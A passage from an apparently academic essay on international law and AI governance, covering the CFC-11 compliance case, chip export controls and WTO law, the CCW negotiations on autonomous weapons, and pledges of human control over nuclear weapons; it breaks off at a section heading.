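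In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 25%, or 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000. The growing difference between the northern and southern hemispheres showed that the source was in the north, and other gases in the same air suggested it was in eastern Asia.

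Journalists and campaigners found some of the users within weeks. That July, the Environmental Investigation Agency reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11 to make foam because it was cheaper than the legal alternative. In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations on Jeju, South Korea, and Hateruma, Japan, to estimate that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. That was at least 40 to 60% of the global increase, and most of it came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Nobody located the rest, partly because few stations are close enough to other industrial regions.

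Chinese officials doubted that the illegal plants they had found could explain so much gas. But the government inspected foam factories and closed illegal producers, and in March 2020 a court in Zhejiang province sent a foam manufacturer to prison for ten months. Two papers in *Nature* in 2021 described the result. Global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, about the average for 2008–2012. Emissions from eastern China fell to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, about 10,000 tonnes below their 2014–2017 level.

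The other parties imposed no penalty and mainly asked China for information and better monitoring. Chayes and Chayes would have predicted that this could work. But Beijing had little reason to protect the offenders, which were mostly small private firms, and the Multilateral Fund had agreed in 1999 to pay China $150 million to shut down legal CFC production. The case is weaker evidence of what happens when a government itself wants to break the rule. Detection also depended on the gas escaping into air that foreign scientists could sample, and a data centre gives off nothing comparable.

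### Whether ozone was an easy case

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2007 that the protocol succeeded because it was an extraordinarily good bargain for the United States. The government had estimated that the cuts would cost the country $21 billion and yield about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The country would have gained more than $1.3 trillion even if it had acted alone. On this view, cheap substitutes made the protocol one of the shallow agreements that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom described.

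In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), however, Edward Parson shows that the cheap substitutes mostly came after the limits. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its research on alternatives around 1980 because they would have cost more than CFCs and nobody had to buy them. The treaty guaranteed a market for substitutes, and companies then competed to develop them. Electronics manufacturers, who had used a CFC to clean circuit boards, found they could often use water or skip the cleaning.

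Parson's evidence undermines the claim that governments gave up nothing in 1987, since it shows that they accepted deadlines before they knew what meeting them would cost. But it doesn't make AI a similar case, because people could still have refrigerators without CFCs, whereas a government that accepted a cap on AI capabilities would give up the capabilities it wanted. A requirement to use safer training methods would be closer to the ozone case if those methods worked about as well as the ones they replaced.

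### COCOM and the Toshiba affair

Sellers have also restricted technology without the buyer's agreement. From 1950 the United States and its allies ran the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which kept arms and advanced industrial goods from the Soviet bloc and China. COCOM had no treaty and met in secret in Paris. Members agreed unanimously on lists of restricted goods, and any member could veto another's request to sell a listed item. A government that complied therefore gave up sales that its own officials considered harmless. It could also defy the others, as Britain did in 1957 when, despite American objections, it stopped applying stricter rules to China than to the Soviet bloc.

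COCOM left enforcement to national officials. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union four computer-controlled machines for milling ship propellers, with controllers from Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker. The exporters told Japanese officials that the machines were a simpler model COCOM allowed. Precisely milled propellers make submarines harder to hear, but Soviet submarines had been getting quieter before the machines arrived.

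An employee of the trading company behind the deal told COCOM about it in late 1985, but Japan accepted the company's denials until Washington pressed the matter in 1987. That summer, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and the chairman and president of Toshiba, the parent company, resigned. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year and raised the penalties in its export law. In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine for three years. COCOM could not punish anyone, but Japan could not easily ignore a threat to its sales in the United States.

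### From Wassenaar to the chip controls

COCOM closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later. The arrangement's 42 members include Russia but not China. They agree by consensus on lists of arms and dual-use goods and tell one another about some of the sales they refuse, but each makes its own licensing decisions. The arrangement is not legally binding and no member can veto another's sale, so it cannot stop a government from exporting a listed item. Russia can block additions to the lists, including items that the other members want to keep from Russia.

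James Baker (2024), in *International law and advanced AI*, names COCOM and Wassenaar as possible models for an agreement on AI chips, which governments can count, track and withhold. COCOM is the more useful model because its members shared an adversary and accepted limits on their own sales. It is also harder to recreate, since the allies now depend much more on trade with China than they did on trade with the Soviet Union.

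The United States introduced its main chip controls on 7 October 2022, without waiting for such a group (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security required licences to send China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make advanced chips, and normally refused to grant them. It also claimed authority over chips made abroad with American technology, which include nearly all of the best ones. The bureau defined the restricted chips by their processing power and the speed of their connections to other chips (Gupta and Reddie, *The LLM Mirage*, 2026). Nvidia soon designed versions with slower connections for China, and the bureau restricted those a year later.

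The controls on chipmaking equipment depended on cooperation from the Netherlands and Japan. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the smallest circuits, and Japanese companies make other essential tools. The two governments reached an understanding with Washington in January 2023. Japan restricted exports of 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands restricted exports of some of ASML's older machines in September. The Dutch government had already withheld the newest machines from China. Neither country named China in its rules. ASML's machines contain American components, so Washington could have restricted many of them anyway. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended American authority over foreign-made equipment but exempted countries that had similar controls, such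 as Japan and the Netherlands.

### American reversals in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that gave close allies easy access to chips and set quotas for most other countries. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In December, it allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips of this class. Sales of a chip to China may not exceed half of its American sales, and an independent American laboratory must test each shipment.

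Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. The bureau had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) cites an estimate, made before the latest rule, that overseas rental would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7%.

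The United States acted against both on 16 November 2026. The new rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), requires an exporter to obtain a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide companies based in China or certain other countries with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. The limit equals about 760 H200 chips, and the rule counts linked data centres together. Centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

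The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) reports that billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips had reached data centres used by Chinese AI companies while the Biden rule went unenforced. Gupta and Reddie argue that Washington reverses such controls easily because it never defined the harm it wanted to prevent, so a limit on computing power became something to bargain over. They also note that small models on modest hardware already guide weapons in Ukraine. Their first point is stronger, because a government may reasonably restrict the chips for the most capable models even if it can't restrict every dangerous model. The ozone treaty also regulates a proxy for harm, but its parties chose the proxy together, and no single government can relax it in exchange for a share of the revenue.

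No international rule stopped the United States from tightening or loosening the controls, but a political commitment may have delayed tightening. Trump and Xi had agreed a trade truce in South Korea on 30 October 2025, and ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Trump suggested his commerce secretary may have held back restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. China's foreign ministry called the new rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). But on 24 November China extended its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers need, so it can still retaliate if Washington goes further.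 This standoff fits Guzman's account of reciprocity.

### What trade law says

Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which the World Trade Organization (WTO) administers, forbids members to restrict exports of goods through bans, quotas or licences, so the chip controls breach it unless an exception applies. The ozone treaty's ban on trade with countries that have not joined it would also need an exception, probably the one for protecting health or the one for conserving natural resources, but no state has challenged the ban.

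Article XXI allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests if the action concerns nuclear materials, concerns arms or goods that directly or indirectly supply a military, or is taken in time of war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States has long maintained that only the government taking the action can judge whether the exception applies.

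A WTO panel rejected that reading in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019). Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods from crossing Russian territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia replied that the panel had no power to review a security measure. The panel held that it could decide for itself whether an emergency existed, and that an emergency meant armed conflict or grave international tension, not ordinary political or economic disputes. A state may then define its own security interests, but it must do so in good faith, and the measure must have a plausible connection to them. Russia still won because its conflict with Ukraine plainly qualified as an emergency.

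The chip controls fit the military-supply exception best, since the US government argues that the chips would help China's armed forces. The November 2026 rule supports that argument by exempting systems used by online retailers and social media companies, but the January 2026 conditions weaken it, because a cap tied to American sales looks more like industrial policy.

On 12 December 2022, China requested consultations over the chip controls, the first stage of a WTO dispute. Three days earlier, a WTO panel had rejected the American argument that national security justified tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States refused to accept that ruling, appealed it, and told China that the WTO could not review questions of national security. No panel has ruled on the chip controls.

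A ruling against the United States would have no practical effect. A panel's report becomes binding when the members adopt it, which they cannot do while an appeal is pending. Appeals go to the Appellate Body, which needs three members to hear a case and has had fewer since December 2019 because successive American administrations blocked new appointments. A losing state can therefore block adoption by appealing, and the winner never receives permission to retaliate.

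The WTO's dispute system constrained China when it worked. In 2014 the WTO ruled against China's export quotas on rare earths, metals essential to magnets and electronics, and China abolished the quotas the following January. Prices had collapsed by then, so complying cost China less than it would have in 2011.

China could still get a final ruling against the Netherlands or Japan, because China, Japan and the European Union belong to a group of WTO members that have agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration. The United States is not a member of the group. China has complained about the Dutch and Japanese controls at WTO meetings but does not appear to have brought a case. Doing so would raise the same questions about its own restrictions on gallium.

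## The talks on autonomous weapons

Chip controls affect what weapons an army can build, while the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how it may use them. Since 2014 governments have been discussing in Geneva whether that law needs a new treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's intervention. These talks are the longest-running attempt to write binding international law for a use of AI. In November 2026 the governments agreed to draft a text that may or may not be binding.

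Some autonomous weapons are decades old. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy first put on warships in 1980, can detect and shoot down incoming missiles by itself. The Israeli Harpy drone of the 1990s circles until it detects a radar, then dives into it. Both attack objects that are fairly easy to recognise. People now worry more about weapons that use AI to look for vehicles or people in places where civilians live. According to activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), armies have already used drones that strike independently in a few conflicts, though not yet widely.

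### The law that already applies

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. The rule of distinction allows armies to attack only fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive" compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to check the target, and to call the attack off if the target turns out to be civilian. The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts the core of these rules as customary law.

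All three rules call for human judgement, but with an autonomous weapon people must make that judgement before the attack. A commander who sends drones to search a valley for six hours must decide at launch whether the harm to civilians would be excessive, without knowing which vehicles the drones will find or who will be near them. This is harder to judge when the area is larger or the search is longer, so most proposals for regulation limit area, duration and types of target. These limits help less when the targets are people, because the law protects soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, and software that reliably recognises a uniform may not recognise surrender.

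Article 36 of the protocol requires a state to determine whether international law would forbid using a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". No international body sees these reviews, governments do not have to publish them, and only a minority of states are known to have a regular procedure. Software makes the reviews harder, because an update can change how a weapon behaves after lawyers have approved it. The United States reviews weapons under its own policy. A Pentagon directive of 2012, revised in 2023, also required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but this does not mean a person must approve each target.

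The Martens clause is named after a Russian delegate to the Hague conference of 1899. In cases that no treaty covers, it leaves civilians and combatants under the protection of custom, the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch argued in 2018 that fully autonomous weapons would violate the clause, but few governments treat it as a ban in itself. In a 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice cited the clause but could not conclude that using nuclear weapons would always be unlawful.

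### From expert meetings to a draft text

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Most of its rules are in separate protocols, each on one kind of weapon, and a protocol binds only the states that accept it. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text.

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties held expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to every party and consists largely of diplomats. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles from the group, which affirm, among other things, that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. Governments already accepted most of this as law, so the principles required few changes from them.

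The group's later instructions moved slowly towards a treaty. In 2021 the parties told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to a report by the United Nations (2022). In 2023 they told it to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, then circulated a draft and revised it after each round of talks.

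Most proposals for the draft had two tiers. The first would prohibit weapons that nobody could use lawfully, for example because their effects are unpredictable. The second would allow other autonomous weapons, with limits on where, for how long and against what they operate. Any agreement was provisional because, according to the draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". But the number of states willing to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later. Belgium warned the other states against a "consensus spree" of deletions, according to the women's peace organisation WILPF.

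The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, gives the fullest account of its contents. Under the report, states should keep the weapons under responsible human command, limit the targets, duration and area of an operation, and be able to switch the weapons off where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's judgement too readily. The report's definition excludes weapons for which the people carrying out the attack choose the specific target and the moment.

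The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, objected that the group had only restated general principles without agreeing on what to prohibit or restrict. A ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but was not included in the final text. The two-tier structure therefore remained mainly in the proposals of states that wanted a treaty. Human Rights Watch was more hopeful, and its *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the report a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

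The UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. These are the results in its disarmament committee:

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
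| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The resolutions have become more demanding. The first asked the secretary-general for a report on governments' views, and the second arranged consultations in New York. The 2026 text called on the CCW's parties to start negotiating. The United States supported the first two under President Biden and opposed the next two under President Trump. China has abstained each time. (Resolution 80/23, on AI in nuclear command, is separate.)

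### The November 2026 conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with several proposals for talks on autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted negotiators to draft a binding protocol within a year. Magnus Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that their plan left the prohibitions to the negotiators, who would build on the September report. In *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026), Løvold reported that Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on the subject, proposed allowing two years. The United States wanted a non-binding text and a five-year mandate.

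| Plan | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | Binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | "Instrument" of undecided status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the parties never adopted one. Midway through the week, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

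*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened next. A clear majority backed the plan for a protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening all its main provisions were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed words. On Friday night the majority made several concessions. The protocol became an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. Under the draft at about two in the morning, the group would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by half past three.

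Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and his details of the closed meetings are second-hand. The final document does not name the states that objected. But a working paper of 4 November records American opposition to a binding text, and Jurist also names the United States and Russia as the main opponents of a mandate to negotiate.

Early on 21 November, the parties adopted a mandate (CCW/CONF.VII/11) for the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without prejudging its nature. According to 日本時事新聞, the instrument is to set out the principles and requirements of humanitarian law that apply to these weapons, and how states should carry them out. The group will also consider whether to codify or develop that law. It meets next on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027. Its report to the parties' annual meeting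 in 2028 must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether to adopt it as a binding protocol. Both the group and the annual meeting work by consensus, so a government that opposes a protocol can block it in either body.

The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The group must now write an instrument, whereas before it only had to list possible elements of one. The verb "elaborate" is not an advance, because it was already in the 2021 mandate. In 2023, António Guterres had called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

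### Blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions

The consensus rule has not always prevented a ban. In October 1995, at a conference in Vienna, the CCW's parties adopted a protocol banning laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The Pentagon had been developing lasers that could do this, and a Chinese company had advertised one that spring, but no army had made them standard equipment. The United States dropped its opposition shortly before the conference. The ban was also narrow, letting armies keep lasers that measure distance, guide bombs or dazzle people temporarily, even if these sometimes blinded someone by accident. By May 2026 the protocol had 111 parties.

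At the same conference, the parties failed to agree on a ban on landmines, which many armies already relied on, and in 1996 they settled for tighter restrictions. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited willing governments to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines by the end of 1997. They negotiated it in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, among other changes, and refused to sign when the others turned these down. Norway led a similar effort to ban cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, after the parties to the CCW failed to agree on negotiations in 2006. In May 2008, 107 governments adopted that ban in Dublin. The United States, Russia, China and India have joined neither treaty.

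Leaving the CCW let the majority write stronger rules, but the states with the largest stocks did not join. Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million mines. The treaties also had some influence on states that stayed out, since the United States used almost no anti-personnel mines after 1991. That influence weakened during the war in Ukraine, where Russia laid mines on a huge scale and both sides fired cluster munitions. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and agreed to send anti-personnel mines in 2024, although Ukraine belonged to the landmine treaty.

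Five European states have since left that treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025, and Finland and Poland followed that summer. All five border Russia, and their governments argued that they could not give up a defensive weapon that Russia was free to use. The last withdrawal took effect in February 2026, after the required six months' notice. Lithuania had also left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, the first country to do so.

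Ukraine's exit was harder, because under Article 20 of the landmine treaty a withdrawal by a state at war does not take effect until the war ends. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The treaty has no clause on suspension, and several members objected. Article 20 was meant to keep the ban in force when it would matter most, but it gives a state that fears invasion a reason to withdraw before a war starts.

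These withdrawals are a bad sign for an autonomous weapons treaty without Russia. The five states kept their promise while they thought a land war unlikely, and reconsidered when their neighbour Russia, which had made no such promise, invaded Ukraine. They might refuse to join a ban on autonomous weapons at all, because Ukraine's defence already depends heavily on drones.

Governments that want a treaty could still take it to the General Assembly. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked a treaty on the arms trade at a conference that required consensus. The treaty's supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3.

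### Whether existing law is enough

In its working paper, the United States argued that governments could revise a non-binding text as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armies use them properly. A weapon that finds and hits one vehicle may well do less damage than shelling the whole field. Russia holds that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. India has called a binding treaty premature.

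Supporters of a treaty reply that governments agree on the principles but disagree about what they require of a machine. Two governments that accept the principle of distinction may still reach different decisions about a weapon whose choice of target nobody can explain, and Article 36 lets each decide in private. The laser ban is a precedent for settling such disagreements by treaty. Humanitarian law already forbade weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, but governments disagreed about whether deliberate blinding counted, and the protocol settled the question for those that joined.

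The American point about protecting civilians is a good argument against a total ban on autonomous weapons, but most supporters of a treaty do not propose one. The ICRC would ban unpredictable weapons and those that target people, and restrict the others, so a homing weapon aimed at tanks could remain legal. The argument about flexibility is more serious, because a ratified definition could soon be out of date. Negotiators could partly address this problem by putting broad duties in the treaty and technical details in an annex that is easier to amend, as the Montreal Protocol's parties do with their schedules.

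Verification is a harder problem for the supporters. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may look identical, and a software update can turn the first into the second. Armies have a strong reason to install that update, because a drone whose radio link is jammed can reach its target only if it can finish the attack alone. In terms of the earlier compliance formula, cheating would bring a large gain and other states might not notice it. Most of the law of war has no inspectors, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably have to rely on the internal legal procedures that Koh described, which give an enemy little assurance of compliance.

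It also matters which states join, not just that the count is 98. 日本時事新聞 argues that without the United States, Russia, China and North Korea, a protocol would bind Japan while leaving its neighbours' weapons unregulated. By that reasoning, a weaker text that includes the main military powers may be worth more to Japan than a stronger one without them, but only if the weaker text would change those powers' behaviour.

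### Political declarations on military AI

Governments have tried non-binding agreements on military AI since 2023. In February 2023, the Biden administration launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. States that endorse it promise to conduct legal reviews of weapons, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train operators, test systems thoroughly and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but not Russia or China. Its commitments resemble existing American policy, so the United States, its main sponsor, had to change little to meet them.

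The Netherlands and South Korea started a parallel series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, the United States and China endorsed a general call to action. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, supported a more detailed "Blueprint for Action".

The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Of the 85 countries present, only 35 signed its declaration, including Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine. The declaration affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and called for clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing. It also asked governments to share information about their national oversight, where security allowed. China and the United States did not sign. Nine months later, the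 United States told the CCW's parties that a non-binding text was the best way to regulate autonomous weapons.

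## Human control over nuclear weapons

In 2024 the United States and China agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, although neither joined the broader 2026 declaration on military AI. No treaty contains this rule. Governments have developed it since 2022 through policy papers, summit statements and a UN General Assembly vote.

| Date | Who | Wording |
|---|---|---|
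| June 2022 | Britain | "Human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times |
| July 2022 | United States, Britain, France | "Human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| October 2022 | United States | A human "in the loop" for the same kinds of action |
| 16 November 2024 | United States, China | "Maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
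| 1 December 2025 | UN General Assembly | "Human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems |
| 19 November 2026 | United States, China (American account) | Humans "involved" in major military decisions |

In a joint text written in July 2022 for the NPT's review conference, the United States, the United Kingdom and France pledged to keep human control over both the decision to use nuclear weapons and the actions that inform it. Theirs is the broadest of the national pledges because it covers those actions. The United States put a nearly identical sentence in the first version of its Political Declaration on military AI in February 2023, but dropped it from the version that other states endorsed that November. In May 2024, Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly invited China and Russia to match the pledge. China made a narrower pledge six months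 later, covering only the decision itself, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. Russia does not appear to have made a comparable pledge.

Congress later put a version of the pledge into law through a defence act of December 2024, which makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use. Koh would see this as an international norm entering a government's own rules, although later officials can reinterpret a statement of policy more easily than a prohibition.

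### Why the nuclear states did not vote for resolution 80/23

The UN General Assembly's resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), makes a broader demand than the Lima statement. It covers the whole command system, including the sensors that report an attack and the links that carry orders. The Assembly also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines affirming that their command systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to voluntarily tell other governments how they ensure this. It put the subject on the agenda of its next session, in autumn 2026.

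The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, and six of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea). The other three (China, India and Pakistan) abstained. None of the nine voted for the resolution, although four had already promised human control in some form.

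A commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, summarises their explanations. The United States, Britain and France said that the text left out the possible benefits of AI for nuclear command systems, and China gave similar reasons. Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to take up the subject before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. Pakistan objected that the text left out other dangers of combining AI with nuclear weapons and did not account for differences in how nuclear states manage their command systems and what they disclose.

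The Western objection is accurate, since the only benefits of AI that the resolution mentions concern disarmament, such as better verification. But a government could accept human control and still use AI to reduce false alarms, so the omission seems a weak reason for voting against. RSIS suspects that the opponents wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct. The American explanation of a related committee vote in November 2025 supports this. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the American delegation said a broader resolution on military AI could lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. A government can choose the wording of its own pledge and change it later, whereas a demand from the Assembly gives 118 other governments a text to cite.

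### The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026

Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. His account is the main evidence for it. He used the administration's preferred term, "super intelligence", or SI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions from the interview. Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

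The first promise would cover a drone choosing which truck to hit, while the others would leave out most of the weapons that delegates in Geneva were arguing about that same night. A nuclear strike would surely count as a major operation, but "involved" is a weaker word than "control", since an officer who presses a button whenever a computer tells him to is involved but not in control.

The Chinese account does not confirm any of the three. In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), a report on the meeting by China's state news agency, Xinhua, Xi says the two countries should guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control at all times, but nobody mentions military decisions. Xi had used the same phrase at the White House in September, when Trump resisted curbs on AI, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Beijing may therefore regard the phrase as a general principle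 rather than a promise about its armed forces.

The American and Chinese governments use different names for the technology. 赵 (2026), in *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问*, quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson who said in September that China respected the American term, without adopting it. Neither government appears to have published a text of the understanding, and neither has explained how it will work, as Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

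### Whether such statements bind

These pledges might be legally binding even though none is presented that way, because the International Court of Justice has held one government to its public announcements and another to the minutes of a meeting.

In 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the Pacific. France denied that the court had jurisdiction and did not appear. Between June and October 1974, its president and ministers announced publicly, including on television and at the General Assembly, that that summer's tests would be the last above ground. In *Nuclear Tests* (1974), the court held by nine votes to six that these statements bound France to stop, so no dispute remained to decide. A public declaration binds a state that intends to be bound, even if no other state accepts it or gives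 anything in return. Judges infer that intention from the words and the circumstances, and they interpret statements narrowly when they limit a state's freedom of action. Critics doubt that France meant to make a legal promise and suspect that the judges wanted to avoid a harder case.

Later judgments made the test more demanding. In 1986 the court held that Mali was not bound by its president's remark to a journalist that it would accept an African commission's findings on its border with Burkina Faso. One reason was that the two countries could have made an ordinary agreement if they had wanted one. In 2006 the court accepted that a minister responsible for a specialised field may bind a state by a statement, but only on matters within that field.

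The Western pledges of 2022 are most like the French announcements. They are public and state what the governments will do, and the joint pledge went to all the parties to the NPT. But France announced the end of a particular activity while two countries were suing France over it, whereas the joint pledge describes "long-standing policy", which governments normally remain free to change. The joint pledge is probably not binding if read narrowly. The Lima statement is weaker, because the leaders only affirmed "the need" for human control and could have signed an agreement if they had wanted one. Bessent's interview is weaker still, because military commitments are outside a Treasury secretary's field and he was describing an understanding rather than making a commitment.

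*Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994) supplies the test for whether a joint statement by two governments is an international agreement. In December 1990 the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia signed minutes of their talks in Doha about islands and waters that Qatar and Bahrain both claimed. The minutes gave Saudi mediators until the following May, after which the parties could take the dispute to the International Court of Justice, and Qatar did so. Bahrain's minister protested that he had signed only a record of a political understanding. The court held that the minutes were an international agreement whatever he had intended, because they listed commitments that the governments had accepted, rather than just summarising a discussion.

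The Lima statement would probably fail this test too. Each government issued its own account, there was no signed text, and the sentence on nuclear weapons did not commit either side to a particular act. International law also recognises unwritten agreements, but to rely on one, a government would have to prove what Trump and Xi said in Shenzhen and that they meant to create obligations. If signed minutes exist and contain specific commitments, the understanding could be binding whatever the two governments now call it. Even then, one government could not sue the other unless both agreed to go to court, because neither accepts the court's general jurisdiction.

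Resolution 80/23 is not binding either, though such resolutions can be evidence of customary law. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice found that earlier resolutions condemning their use did not show that states accepted a legal ban, because so many states had voted against them or abstained. That reasoning applies more strongly to Resolution 80/23, since the dissenters include every state that the rule would specially affect.

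### Evidence from the nuclear taboo

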